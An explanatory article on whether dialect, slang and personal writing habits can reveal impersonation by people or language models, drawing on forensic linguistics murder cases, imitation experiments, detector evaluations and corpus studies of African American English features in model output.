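# Can Dialect, Slang and Personal Style Expose Language Models That Impersonate People?

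## What counts as a linguistic tell, and how it is scored

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models and will write in almost any voice a user asks for, including that of a real person whose messages the user has pasted in. This is useful for drafting a speech, but it also helps people pass as somebody else, such as a relative in trouble or a local in an online forum. Efforts to catch impersonators by their language draw on forensic linguistics, in which linguists compare disputed texts, such as ransom notes and wills, with texts of known origin. They also draw on newer software that tries to recognise machine-written text regardless of who supposedly wrote it.

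A tell is any feature of wording, grammar, spelling or punctuation that makes it more likely that a text is not by its claimed writer. It may be a word she would never use. It may also be something missing, or something that turns up too often, which is harder to spot. Take this invented text message, of the sort a model might send in an aunt's name:

> hi Sam its aunt Deb, new number, my old phone is toast lol. the car needs fixed before friday; can you spot me $300? dont tell your mom yet. love you to bits and pieces, D

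Suppose the real Deb lives near Pittsburgh and has been texting her nephew for years. Sam can then check several kinds of cue against her.

### Register, slang, dialect and idiolect

Linguists use the word "variety" for any identifiable type of language, from English as a whole down to the speeches of one politician. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, sort varieties by who produces the language, in what situation and in what period. Register is the part of language that varies with the situation. The missing apostrophes and the lower-case *friday* suit a text message but would look careless in a work email from the same person.

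*Toast* for "broken" and *spot me* for "lend me" are slang, which *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (Wu and Sun, 2025) describes as creative, short-lived informal language. Because slang changes quickly, it reflects a particular period as well as a tone, and an impostor can use slang from the wrong period.

*The car needs fixed* is a dialect form found in both British and American English, though most speakers would write "needs fixing" or "needs to be fixed". Duncan (2025) gives the usual account in *Placing the "Needs Washed" Construction in a Broader Settler Colonial Context*, which is that Scots-Irish migrants brought the form to America in the colonial period. Language Log's *Annals of "needs washed"* places it mostly in the North Midland region of the United States.

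Grieve and colleagues use "dialect" for any variety that depends on the speaker's background. In the narrower sense, a dialect is a regional or ethnic variety, while a sociolect is the variety of a social group, such as a profession or an age group. A variety can be both. *DrawL* (2024), a study of how image generators handle dialect, classifies African American English (AAE), which many but not all Black Americans speak, as a dialect and a sociolect. Linguists agree that such varieties have their own grammatical rules, as the standard variety does. An imitator who uses dialect features without following those rules will therefore produce sentences that no speaker of the dialect would.

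Idiolect is the narrowest variety, the language habits of one person. Deb's candidates are the sign-off *love you to bits and pieces* and the semicolon, which is rare in text messages. Neither proves much alone. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, follows the forensic linguist Malcolm Coulthard in locating individuality in the combination of many unremarkable choices. The linguist Andrea Nini attributes this individuality to the different stock of ready-made word sequences that each person builds up. Mikros gives the example of the Unabomber case, in which twelve items, among them *at any rate*, *clearly* and *presumably*, together linked an anonymous manifesto to Ted Kaczynski's writings.

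These labels are useful for sorting, but they overlap. For example, *lol* is both slang and part of the texting register. According to *Variation is the Norm* (2026), linguists have to define where one variety stops and the next begins. In practice, if Sam mistakes *needs fixed* for Deb's personal quirk when half her street writes that way, he will trust it far too much as a sign that she wrote a message.

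### What people notice and what they miss

Sam will notice the sign-off at once, but he is much less likely to know how often his aunt writes *the* or how she uses semicolons.

*Towards a Cognitively Realistic Model of Meaningful Sociolinguistic Variation* (2016) summarises how the sociolinguist William Labov, who studied the speech of New Yorkers in the 1960s, sorted linguistic features by how aware of them people seem to be. Indicators differ between social classes but stay the same when a speaker takes more care. Markers do change with care, even if nobody remarks on them. Stereotypes are features that people name and talk about, such as "dropping one's g's". Labov also found that speakers typically reported using the prestigious forms more often than they did in his interviews. He held that people socially judge words and sounds, but mostly not deeper structure such as syntax. The 2016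 chapter criticises his model for relying too heavily on prestige. All of this concerns speech, so it may not apply to text messages.

The *needs fixed* construction shows that awareness of a feature also depends on the reader. A Pittsburgh woman told the radio programme A Way with Words, in the item *Pittsburgh Language*, that she was surprised when people at college corrected her for saying "the car needs washed", which to her was ordinary English. If Sam grew up nearby, he may not notice the one feature that a reader from elsewhere would mark.

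Function words are small grammatical words like *the*, *of* and *with*. Kestemont (2014), in *Function Words in Authorship Attribution*, reports that they make up less than 0.04% of English vocabulary but over half of the words in daily speech. Earlier scholars tried to identify authors from checklists of striking features, but Kestemont points out that forgers notice these features too and copy them first. Function words seem to escape a writer's conscious control. They also depend less on topic and provide plenty of observations even in a modest text. To illustrate how easily people overlook them, Kestemont cites a test in which people count the letter *f* in a short sentence that contains six. Most find four or five because they skip the ones in *of*. He cautions that the test concerns readers, and that writers may pay more attention to such words.

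Another reason for caution is that language models do not overlook function words as a human forger might. A model computes a probability for *of* in the same way as for *toast*, so the psychological argument for trusting function words does not apply. Only measurement can show whether models get these words right.

Some features fall between the sign-off and the function words, in that an imitator can copy them roughly but still get the details wrong. Somebody scrolling through Deb's messages may see that she likes semicolons and add one. But if she only uses them to join two statements, the semicolon in the message above is wrong for her idiolect because it joins a statement to a question, even though that is acceptable punctuation. An imitator can also get the frequency wrong. If an aunt writes *needs fixed* only now and then, an imitation that uses it every time is a caricature.

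### How a model picks up a voice

In prompted imitation, the user gives the model instructions and perhaps some sample texts, which steer its predictions while they remain in its input but don't change the model itself. In fine-tuned imitation, additional training on a person's or a community's writing changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, so the model can reproduce the writing habits without samples in its input. Both methods start from a model that, as Mikros observes, drifts by default towards the statistical average of its training data. An individual's irregularities are by definition departures from that average.

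Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, note that training often gives a stronger and more persistent match than prompting. It also takes far more text: their trained models learned from up to 3,000 passages apiece by seven famous authors, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) worked with ordinary people's emails, blogs, news articles and forum posts. They gave each prompted model five samples, reasoning that most users have written too little for training to work. An impostor with access to someone's whole mailbox may not face that limit.

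### Is it a machine, and is it her?

The message to Sam impersonates a specific person, Deb, and can be compared with years of her genuine texts. An account that poses as "a Pittsburgh local" or "a Black voter" can only be compared with how members of that group tend to write. No member uses every feature of a dialect, and some use none, so this kind of claim is much harder to refute from language alone. The same cue can also support one claim and weaken another. If Deb has never written *needs fixed*, the phrase counts against her being the writer, even though it supports a claim to be from Pittsburgh.

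For either target, we can ask whether a machine wrote the message and whether the claimed writer did. Machine-text detectors address only the first question. When the claimed writer is an individual, the second is a problem of authorship verification, which *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2024) formally defines as deciding whether the known author of a set of documents also wrote the questioned one. A human swindler who types the message by hand should pass the first test and fail the second. The real Deb might fail the first if she had a chatbot tidy up her request, even though the message is hers.

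Wang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same imitations. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, imitated people's emails, the verification programs matched 96% of the imitations to the author of a genuine email. GPTZero, a commercial detector, classified only 17% of them as human. For news articles, the figures were 95% and 0.08%.

The verification figures overstate how well the model imitates personal style, though. GPT-4o wrote each imitation from a summary of the genuine text it was compared with, so the two covered the same content. When GPT-4o had only the summary and no sample of the person's writing, the programs still accepted 85% of the emails and 93% of the news articles. Shared subject matter probably explains much of that acceptance. On blogs, the programs accepted only 19% of the imitations, even when GPT-4o had samples.

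The two questions also overlap in practice. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, suspect that some verifiers reject AI imitations partly because the imitations read like machine text. These verifiers use style embeddings, lists of numbers computed from each text so that texts by the same writer lie close together. A machine-written text may lie far from everyone's writing. Rejecting it is then correct, but doesn't show that the verifier can recognize Deb's habits.

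### False positive rate, AUROC and likelihood ratio

The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a detector flags as machine-written. If it flags 6 of 200 messages that Deb really wrote, the rate is 3%. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPTZero correctly classified between 99.2% and 100% of the human-written texts, depending on the genre, so its false positive rate was at most 0.8%. The chance that a flagged message was written by a person is a different figure, because it also depends on how common machine-written messages are.

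Most detectors give each text a score and count it as machine-written if the score is above a chosen threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one. Suppose three machine texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three human texts score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The machine text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The choice of threshold still matters. A threshold of 0.35 catches every machine text but also flags one of the three human texts, while a threshold of 0.55 flags no human texts but misses one machine text.

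An AUROC of 0.5 means the detector does no better than guessing. Below 0.5, it tends to score human texts as more machine-like than machine texts. Gao and colleagues tried seven detectors on ordinary ChatGPT text and found an average AUROC of 0.87. On imitations of famous authors by a small model fine-tuned on their books, the average was 0.32. One detector, Fast-DetectGPT, fell from 0.99 to 0.09. Anyone who knew the scores were reversed could reverse the verdicts and do very well, but someone with a single suspicious text has no way of knowing whether they are.

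Forensic scientists prefer to express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio, which states how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other:

LR = p(evidence | Deb wrote it) / p(evidence | someone else wrote it)

*Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* (2024) explains that the top half of the ratio measures how similar the questioned text is to the known ones, and the bottom half measures how typical that similarity would be of other people. The result therefore depends a good deal on which other writer the examiner has in mind. In an invented example, Deb uses the *needs fixed* construction in 40% of her messages about jobs to be done, and Americans in general use it in 2% of theirs. Finding it in the questioned message gives a ratio of 0.40/0.02 = 20 in favour of Deb. If the alternative is a neighbour, and neighbours use it 20% of the time,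 the ratio drops to 2. If the alternative is a model that has seen her messages and uses it 80% of the time, overdoing her habit, the ratio is 0.5 and the construction counts slightly against her.

A likelihood ratio updates an existing opinion. If the new number and the request for money led Sam to put the odds that the sender was Deb at 1 to 10, a ratio of 20 would raise them to 2 to 1, and a ratio of 0.5 would lower them to 1 to 20. Researchers often report the logarithm of the ratio, which makes zero the neutral value. In Zeng and Nini's experiments, a positive value means that the verifier accepted an imitation as genuine, and a negative value means that it rejected the imitation.

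### What "reliable" has to mean

A method for catching impostors is reliable if it makes few errors on genuine writers, on texts of realistic length, against a model that was not used to develop it. Mikros notes that a method's known or potential error rate is one of the factors United States federal judges weigh before admitting expert evidence. *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* adds that an error rate means little unless the test reproduced the conditions of the case and used relevant data.

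Length is the condition that everyday messages are least likely to meet. In *Strength of forensic text comparison evidence from stylometric features*, Ishihara (2017) reached an accuracy of about 76% with 500 words and about 94% with 2,500. The message to Sam has only 36 words. If an impostor keeps the conversation going, there is more text to analyse, but the money may be gone by then.

Genre also affects accuracy. Nini and colleagues cite tests of a well-regarded verification method that compares the questioned text with writing by the suspect and by other people. On chat logs, it was right 92% of the time when the other people's texts were also chat logs, but only 54% of the time, little better than chance, when they were business emails or academic articles.

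Wang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash the same email task as GPT-4o, with the same five samples per text. GPTZero classified 54% of Gemini's imitations as human, compared with 17% of GPT-4o's. They suspect that GPTZero's makers had tuned it to OpenAI's models. If so, the lower figure reflects GPTZero's training more than how well either model writes like a particular person.

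## Human impostors: criminal cases and imitation experiments

Several murderers have sent messages in a victim's name to make it look as though the victim was still alive, and police asked linguists to compare these messages with the victim's genuine ones. Researchers have also had volunteers imitate a novelist's prose, a chat partner or a regional accent, which lets them count how often imitators succeed.

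### The phones of Danielle Jones and Jenny Nicholl

Danielle Jones was fifteen when she disappeared from East Tilbury, in Essex, on 18 June 2001. Within hours, somebody sent two text messages from her phone, and police suspected her uncle, Stuart Campbell. The linguist Malcolm Coulthard compared the messages with Danielle's earlier texts. The University of Granada's *Introduction to the case* lists five differences. Danielle texted in lower case, but both messages were in capitals. She wrote *wat*, *why*, *every1* and *at the mo*, where one of the messages had *wot*, *y*, *eveone* and *at moment*.

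The capitals and *eveone* are weak evidence, since anyone can switch to capitals by pressing a key and *eveone* looks like a typing slip. *Wot* is stronger evidence if Danielle had settled on *wat*, because both are informal spellings of the same word. Coulthard concluded that she was unlikely to have written the messages. Phone records also placed her phone and Campbell's within range of the same mast when one of the messages was sent. A jury convicted Campbell of murder in December 2002. In *Text messaging forensics*, the forensic linguist Tim Grant calls this the first case of its type in the UK courts and writes that the linguistic evidence was at least part of the reason for the verdict.

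Nineteen-year-old Jenny Nicholl disappeared from Richmond, in North Yorkshire, on 30 June 2005. Later messages from her phone said she was living in Scotland with a boyfriend. This time Coulthard had texts from both Nicholl and the suspect, her lover David Hodgson, and he picked out nine features that distinguished their writing. Eleven of Nicholl's messages are now public, along with seven of Hodgson's and four disputed ones. Hodgson wrote two of his seven at a police interview, where he could have disguised his style.

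| Word | Nicholl's messages | Hodgson's ordinary messages | Hodgson at the police interview | Disputed messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am" | *im* | does not occur | *i am* | *i am* |
| "my" | *my* | *me* | *my* | mostly *me*, once *my* |
| "have" | *have* | *ave* | *have* | *ave* |
| "phone" | *fone* | *phone* | *phone* | *phone* |
| *2* for "to" | no space after it | space after it | does not occur | space after it |
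| "with" | *wiv* | does not occur | *with* | *wiv* |

Most rows of the table separate the disputed messages from Nicholl's, but the last one doesn't, because *wiv* also appears in her own texts. An impostor with her phone could have copied the spelling, or he may have spelled the word that way himself.

In *TXT 4N6*, Grant notes that *me* for "my" follows northern English pronunciation. Nicholl lived in the north too but did not write that way, so the form counts against her as the author. It is much weaker evidence that Hodgson wrote the messages, because many other people in North Yorkshire could have used it. Coulthard told the court only that the disputed messages were inconsistent with Nicholl's style and compatible with Hodgson's. When lawyers pressed him, he said that Hodgson was one of a group of possible authors and that the language could not narrow the group further. The jury convicted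 Hodgson in February 2008, and he lost an appeal that challenged the linguistic evidence.

### How strong the evidence was

Grant later used the public messages to quantify the comparison. He recorded which of Coulthard's forms each message contained and calculated Jaccard's coefficient for pairs of messages. This is the number of forms found in both messages divided by the number found in at least one. For example, one of Hodgson's ordinary texts has *ave*, *me* for "my" and a *2* with a space after it. One of the disputed messages has all three, and also *cya* and *shit*. The two share three forms out of five, so their score is 0.6.

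Most pairs scored far lower, because a short text can contain only a few of the forms. Nicholl's messages averaged 0.23 when Grant paired them with one another, and Hodgson's averaged 0.11. The disputed messages were significantly less similar to Nicholl's than hers were to each other. The same comparison with Hodgson's messages showed no significant drop in similarity. But with so few texts, a test can easily miss a real difference, so the result for Hodgson is weak evidence that he wrote the disputed messages.

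The statistics have other problems. Eleven messages make 55 different pairs, but Grant counted each pair twice, for a total of 110, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. He also reports a score of zero for every pair that combined a Nicholl message with a Hodgson one. That is hard to reconcile with the messages, since *my* occurs both in Nicholl's messages and in the two that Hodgson wrote for the police. Grant says that his figures add little support to Coulthard's description, and he offers them mainly to demonstrate a method.

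He shows more clearly how to weigh a single spelling in another case, where he had about 200 known messages from each of two people. Author A always wrote *just*, while Author B used that spelling about a third of the time and wrote *jst* otherwise. When *just* appears in a disputed message, the likelihood ratio is therefore 1 divided by 1/3, or about 3, in favour of A. An examiner who looked only for odd spellings would miss this evidence, because *just* is the standard spelling.

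A ratio of this kind compares two people. Grant calls the difference between their styles pair-wise distinctiveness, and contrasts it with population-level distinctiveness, which is how unusual someone's style is among texters in general. Pair-wise distinctiveness may be enough if the police can show that only two people had access to the phone. Otherwise the linguist needs a large collection of comparable messages to find out how many other people write *jst*.

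Coulthard's method also left the choice of features to the expert. Grant points out that an expert who knows whom the police suspect may unintentionally choose the features that fit. He tried to guard against this in the case of Christopher Birks, who killed his wife Amanda in Stoke-on-Trent in 2009 and sent texts from her phone to suggest that she was going about her day at home. Progress since then has been slow. In *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* (2022), Grant wrote that the field still lacked proper validation studies for casework, and that he knew of no reports of linguists using likelihood ratios in it. So nobody can say how often the method used in the Jones and Nicholl cases would have pointed to the wrong person.

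### Jamie Starbuck's semicolons

Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie in 2010 and then sent emails in her name. Her sister told reporters that the family had believed for nearly three years that Debbie was alive and travelling, according to the NZ Herald. The emails gave investigators much more text than a handful of phone messages. Starbuck had deliberately tried to copy one of his wife's habits.

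Debbie used semicolons very often, while Jamie used few. A count of semicolons alone would have made the disputed emails look more like hers than his. But Roemling and Grieve (2024) explain in *Forensic Authorship Analysis* that semicolons were even more frequent in the emails than they had ever been in Debbie's writing, and that their grammatical function matched Jamie's usage rather than hers. The analysts concluded that he had noticed how often she used semicolons and raised his own rate to match, but had not noticed how she used them.

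*The Starbuck Case* (Grant and Grieve, 2022) describes how the two analysts, Grant and Jack Grieve, divided the work to limit bias. Grant dealt with the police and controlled which texts Grieve saw, and Grieve did the analysis. Grant has since turned this into a general procedure, with a manager controlling the texts. The analyst first sees only texts of known authorship, lists features that separate the writers, and may not change the list afterwards. If there is enough material, the manager holds back some known texts to check that the analyst can use the list to attribute them correctly. The analyst sees the disputed texts last. Grant admits that the procedure can't remove all bias, because disputed messages tend to reveal what happened in the crime.

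Starbuck admitted the murder and received a 30-year sentence, according to *Killer* (2013), a news item from the LCCSA, a London solicitors' association. His case is a more useful test than most because his guilt doesn't rest on the linguists' opinion.

A dialect word can give a writer away in the same way. Roemling and Grieve describe a ransom note in which a kidnapper asked for the money to be left in a "trash kan" on "the devil strip". He misspelled *can* but got harder words right, which suggested that he was only pretending to be poorly educated. People use *devil strip* mainly in Akron, Ohio, so the phrase helped investigators narrow down the suspects. The kidnapper disguised his spelling, which everyone knows people judge, but left in *devil strip*, probably because he didn't think of it as regional.

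These cases fit the idea that impostors copy what they notice, but they are a selective sample, because an impostor who gets everything right may never come to a linguist's attention. Grant looked at 186 phones that police in Northamptonshire had seized over three months. For only twelve phones was there doubt in the files about who had sent some of the messages, and nobody had hired a linguist for any of those. The linguists in the murder cases also had reasons for suspicion that Debbie Starbuck's relatives lacked when they opened her emails.

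### Volunteers who imitated another writer

An experiment avoids this selection because the researchers know who wrote every text. *Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) tested whether amateurs could defeat stylometry, the statistical analysis of writing style. Each of the 57 participants supplied at least 6,500 words of their existing prose, then wrote about 500 words in which they tried to hide their style and another 500 in which they imitated the novelist Cormac McCarthy. For the imitation, they read an extract from his novel *The Road* and narrated their own day in the same manner.

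The software was accurate on the participants' ordinary prose. When they hid their style, it did no better than random guessing. When they imitated McCarthy, it attributed up to 67% of the passages to him, depending on the method. The participants knew nothing about stylometry, were not professional writers and spent little time on the task. The experiment suggests that writers can mislead the software by changing their whole style instead of swapping a few words, even if they have little conscious control over their function words.

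The imitations may still have been poor, because the software had to choose the most likely author from a fixed list. A passage only had to look more like McCarthy than like anyone else on the list. McCarthy's style is also unusually easy to recognise, with its bare sentences and missing quotation marks. A husband who imitates his wife's emails has a less obvious style to copy, and a linguist can conclude that she didn't write them without having to name another author.

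In *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online* (2012), the same three researchers then tested whether software could at least detect that a writer was disguising their style. It separated deceptive passages from ordinary ones with 96.6% accuracy. That figure probably overstates the method's accuracy, because the deceptive passages all answered the same two assignments while the ordinary ones came from people's earlier work. Still, the software could often detect an imitation even when it could no longer identify the author.

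### Officers who take over a conversation

Police also sometimes need to impersonate a particular person. If a child has been talking online with an abuser, an undercover officer may take over the child's account to identify and arrest the abuser. This is much harder than faking a single text, because the abuser knows how the child writes and can ask questions.

Grant and the linguist Nicci MacLeod studied this problem in *Assuming Identities Online* (2016), using staged instant-message conversations. Partway through a chat, another person replaced one of the participants and tried to keep up the same style, while the person at the other end tried to spot the change. The experiments were meant to show how much an impersonator needs to know about someone's language to make the switch convincing. The paper mainly argues for running such experiments and doesn't analyse the results in detail,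 so it gives no success rate to compare with the 67% for McCarthy.

The undercover officers they work with have to learn the child's spelling and vocabulary, and also how the child opens a conversation, changes the subject and responds to a request, because the abuser will notice if a talkative child starts giving one-word answers. In their theory of authorship, which Grant summarises, a person's stock of linguistic resources both enables and limits the identities they can perform. An officer can learn that a child writes *dnt*, but may still not know the slang or school gossip needed to answer the next question.

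### Fake accents in Britain and Ireland

The largest of these experiments tested listeners instead of readers. Jonathan Goodman of the University of Cambridge led the 2024 study, which tested whether people in Britain and Ireland can tell when somebody is faking an accent. It covered the accents of north-east England, Belfast, Dublin, Bristol, Glasgow and Essex, as well as Received Pronunciation, the standard British accent. About 50 speakers recorded short sentences in their own accents and then mimicked other accents. The sentences, such as "Kit strutted across the room", contained sounds that differ between the accents. The researchers kept the recordings they judged closest to the real accents.

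Each listener heard 12 recordings, six by genuine speakers and six by mimics, so guessing would be right half the time. In the first phase, the speakers judged recordings of their own accents and gave 618 responses. In the second, more than 900 people from across the UK and Ireland, whatever their own accent, gave another 11,672. Overall, listeners were right just over 60% of the time. Native speakers of an accent tended to do better than other listeners, some groups of whom did worse than chance.

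| Listeners judging their own accent | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scotland, north-east England, Ireland and Northern Ireland | roughly 65% to 85% |
| London, Essex and Bristol | just over 50% to roughly 65–75% |

Listeners from Belfast were the most accurate. The researchers think accuracy depends on how culturally homogeneous an area is. They argue that centuries of tension, particularly with south-east England, led people in Belfast, Glasgow, Dublin and the north-east to treat accent as a sign of who belonged, which made them more alert to outsiders. Londoners hear many accents every day and have less reason to watch for outsiders. Many people with an Essex accent moved there from London only in the past 25 years.

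This account is plausible, but the study did not measure how much conflict the listeners or their ancestors had lived through. Part of the gap may also come from the mimics. If a Belfast accent is harder to fake than an Essex one, Belfast listeners will spot more fakes even if they listen no more carefully.

These figures may not apply to writing. Genuine speakers and mimics read out the same sentences, so listeners could judge only by sound, not by vocabulary or grammar. A mimic has to produce unfamiliar vowels on the spot, whereas someone typing *ave* for "have" only needs to know the spelling. Genuine speakers often don't show their accent in their spelling at all. Readers can also reread a message as many times as they like, while these clips lasted two to three seconds. The researchers expected accuracy to rise with longer clips or a face-to-face conversation, but they did not test either.

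### Questions from an insider

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans ran experiments called the Imitation Game, in which a judge from some group types questions to two hidden people. One belongs to the same group and answers naturally, while the other pretends to belong. The judge then decides from their answers who is who. Alan Turing proposed his test of machine intelligence as a variation on a similar parlour game.

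Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with Interactional Expertise*, ran the imitation game with colour-blind people. Judges with normal vision had trouble identifying colour-blind participants who pretended to have normal colour vision, but colour-blind judges usually caught people with normal vision who pretended to be colour-blind. The researchers explain that colour-blind people learn to talk about colour by spending their whole lives among others who do, while people with normal vision rarely hear colour-blind people discuss what they see. On this explanation, a pretender's success depends on how long they have spent in the group's conversation, even if they have never shared its experience.

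Collins also played the impostor himself, after decades of studying gravitational-wave physicists. He and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven technical questions, and nine other physicists in the field read the answers. Seven of them couldn't tell who was the physicist, and two chose Collins. The judges' own expertise evidently wasn't enough to expose someone who had listened to their colleagues for so long. They also had only a fixed set of answers and couldn't follow up on a reply that seemed slightly off.

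The evidence that insiders are better at spotting impostors is therefore stronger than the evidence that questioning helps. Goodman's listeners generally did better on their own accents, and the colour-blind judges caught pretenders who knew little about colour-blind people's lives. It is reasonable to guess that asking questions also helps, but these experiments varied the judges, the pretenders and the subject matter at the same time, so they cannot show how much it adds.

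Collins's success matters for language models because they too learn from large amounts of other people's talk. A model trained on thousands of conversations among gravitational-wave physicists, or among people from Pittsburgh, has had more exposure to the group than most human impostors. But the training data probably contains very little of a private person's writing, and so few examples of her habits, unless she has published her writing or somebody has supplied her messages.

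## Corpus comparisons of AI-written and human dialect and slang

If long exposure to a group's talk makes a good impostor, a language model should pass as a member of a community more easily than as a specific person. Researchers can test this by getting a model to write the same kind of text as a corpus, a large collection of genuine texts or transcripts, and comparing how often each dialect feature appears in the two. Much of this work on English concerns African American English (AAE), whose grammar linguists have described in detail.

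### Seven features of African American English

Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, counted seven grammatical features of AAE. Habitual *be* marks something that happens regularly, so *He be doing too much* means that he is always doing too much. The null copula is the omission of *is* or *are*, as in *your mama a weight-lifter*. In negative concord, several negative words express a single negation, so *I don't never have no problems* means "I don't ever have any problems". The other four are *ain't*, the *done* in *I done lost my wallet*, double comparatives such as *more happier*, and paired modal verbs such as *might can*.

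The human text came from two corpora. The Corpus of Regional African American Language contains interviews with AAE speakers born between 1890 and 2005, and Dunlap and McCoy used 272 of them. They also sampled about 110,000 tweets, mostly from 2013, by users whose vocabulary suggested that they wrote AAE. They then had GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-27B produce 1,000 interviews each and large batches of tweets. All three models date from 2024 and were fairly small even then. The table gives the number of sentences per 10,000 that contained each feature.

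| Feature | Kind of text | People | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual *be* | interviews | 29.7 | 11.4 | 13.5 | 4.9 |
| Habitual *be* | tweets | 44.1 | 87.9 | 4.3 | 35.8 |
| Negative concord | interviews | 514.9 | 22.6 | 231.4 | 188.5 |
| Negative concord | tweets | 249.8 | 205.0 | 267.3 | 71.7 |
| *ain't* | interviews | 85.2 | 0.7 | 159.4 | 253.9 |
| *ain't* | tweets | 242.3 | 116.3 | 880.5 | 201.8 |
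| *done* | interviews | 11.4 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| *done* | tweets | 13.5 | 3.3 | 66.1 | 13.4 |

In the interviews, all three models used habitual *be* and negative concord less than people did. Gemma used *ain't* about three times as often as the human speakers, while GPT used it only seven times in nearly 98,000 sentences. In the tweets, Llama was the model that overused *ain't*, at more than three and a half times the human rate. GPT left out *is* and *are* almost twice as often as people did in the interviews, but matched them almost exactly in the tweets. A judge therefore can't treat too little dialect or too much *ain't* as the mark of a machine without knowing which model wrote the text and what kind of text it is.

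The prompts probably explain part of the difference, although the change of genre must also have had some effect. Dunlap and McCoy asked for African-American Vernacular English by name for the tweets, but for the interviews they only told the model that it was an African American man or woman from a certain city and should speak naturally. GPT's interviews may therefore show what it writes when nobody asks for dialect. Its tweets are a better guide to what an impostor would get by asking for it.

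Dunlap and McCoy also looked at which grammatical subjects people used with four of the features. In the human tweets, *u* and a form of the n-word were among the ten most common subjects of both *ain't* and habitual *be*. By their count, no model used either feature with either subject. The models never used habitual *be* with *he* or *she* in the tweets, even though GPT used the feature twice as often as people did overall.

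All these figures rely on software to detect the features. Dunlap and McCoy report that it was at least 96% accurate on about 500 sentences they had labelled by hand, but a program could reach that accuracy while missing rare features. At the human rate, 500 interview sentences contain one or two cases of habitual *be*, so a program that found none would still be more than 99% accurate. The null copula is also hard to detect. *Him* and *me* are among its most common "subjects" in the interviews, which suggests that the software mistakenly counted phrases like *made me happy*. The figures for *ain't* should be the most trustworthy, since a program can search for the word itself.

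### How many sentences a judge would need

Suppose a judge uses only negative concord to decide whether GPT-4o-mini or an AAE speaker produced an interview, and assumes that the speaker uses it at the average human rate in the table. A sentence with negative concord gives a likelihood ratio of 514.9/22.6, or about 23, in favour of the human speaker, while a sentence without it favours GPT by a factor of only 1.05. Almost all of GPT's sentences lack negative concord, so evidence that GPT produced the interview builds up slowly.

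If the model uses a feature in a proportion *q* of its sentences and people use it in a proportion *p*, the expected evidence from each sentence the model writes, measured as the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, is:

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

For negative concord, *q* is 0.00226 and *p* is 0.0515, which gives 0.0434 per sentence. A likelihood ratio of 100 to 1 has a logarithm of 4.6, so the judge would need about 4.6/0.0434 = 106 sentences on average. In that many sentences, an average speaker would use negative concord five or six times, and GPT most likely wouldn't use it at all. For habitual *be*, with rates of 11.4 and 29.7 per 10,000, the same calculation gives about 6,300 sentences. The message from "aunt Deb" had four sentences and GPT's interviews averaged 98, so the judge would need roughly one interview for negative concord and 64 for habitual *be*.

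The figure of 106 is optimistic because the calculation assumes that finding the feature in one sentence doesn't make it any more or less likely in the next. But people may use a feature several times in one story and then drop it when the subject changes. Speakers also differ, and a genuine speaker who rarely uses negative concord would look like GPT to this judge after a hundred sentences. Dunlap and McCoy found similar rates in ten random samples of 2,000 human sentences, but random sampling mixes many speakers, which hides the differences between them.

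It also applies only to GPT's interviews. In the tweets, GPT's rate of negative concord was so close to the human rate that the judge would need about 10,500 sentences to tell the two apart. The judge could detect Llama by its overuse of *ain't* after about 89 sentences, fewer than any feature of GPT's tweets would require, but would have to know in advance that the suspected model was Llama.

### Models that recognise a dialect but rarely write it

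A more recent experiment suggests that poor handling of these features isn't the main reason models use them at the wrong rate. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) took 100 five-turn excerpts from the same interview corpus. They chose only interviews in which a Black interviewer knew the speaker well, because people may shift towards standard English with a stranger. A linguist marked every use of five features: habitual *be*, the null copula, negative concord, a missing *-s* as in *when he come down here*, and *was* or *is* with a plural subject, as in *what they was doing*.

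They then asked models to find the features and scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of reported features that were correct with the share of actual features the model found. A perfect score is 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.91 when it could reason before answering and followed instructions it had written for itself. Without the reasoning it scored 0.69, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.65. Most errors were false positives, in which a model reported a feature in ordinary speech.

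In the second part, the models wrote the next turn of each conversation. The prompt outlined what the speaker was about to say but didn't mention dialect. Each set-up produced 5,000 turns, and a separate classifier checked them for the five features. It found at least one in 7.5% of turns from GPT-4.1 mini and 7.1% from Gemini without reasoning. Gemini with reasoning was the best at recognising AAE but used it least, in 5.0% of turns. The classifier found a feature in 14 of the 100 turns that the human speakers produced. With so few human turns, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 22%, so the models seem to use these features less often than the speakers did, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

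Of the 100 human excerpts, 37 contained none of the five features, even though each consisted of five turns of relaxed conversation with a friend or acquaintance. The classifier found no features in 86% of individual human turns and 95% of those by Gemini with reasoning. The absence of all five features from a turn is therefore almost no evidence of an impostor, with a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.86, or about 1.1, in favour of Gemini. Finding a feature is stronger evidence, with a ratio of 0.14/0.05, or 2.8, in favour of the human speaker, but the classifier found none in most turns.

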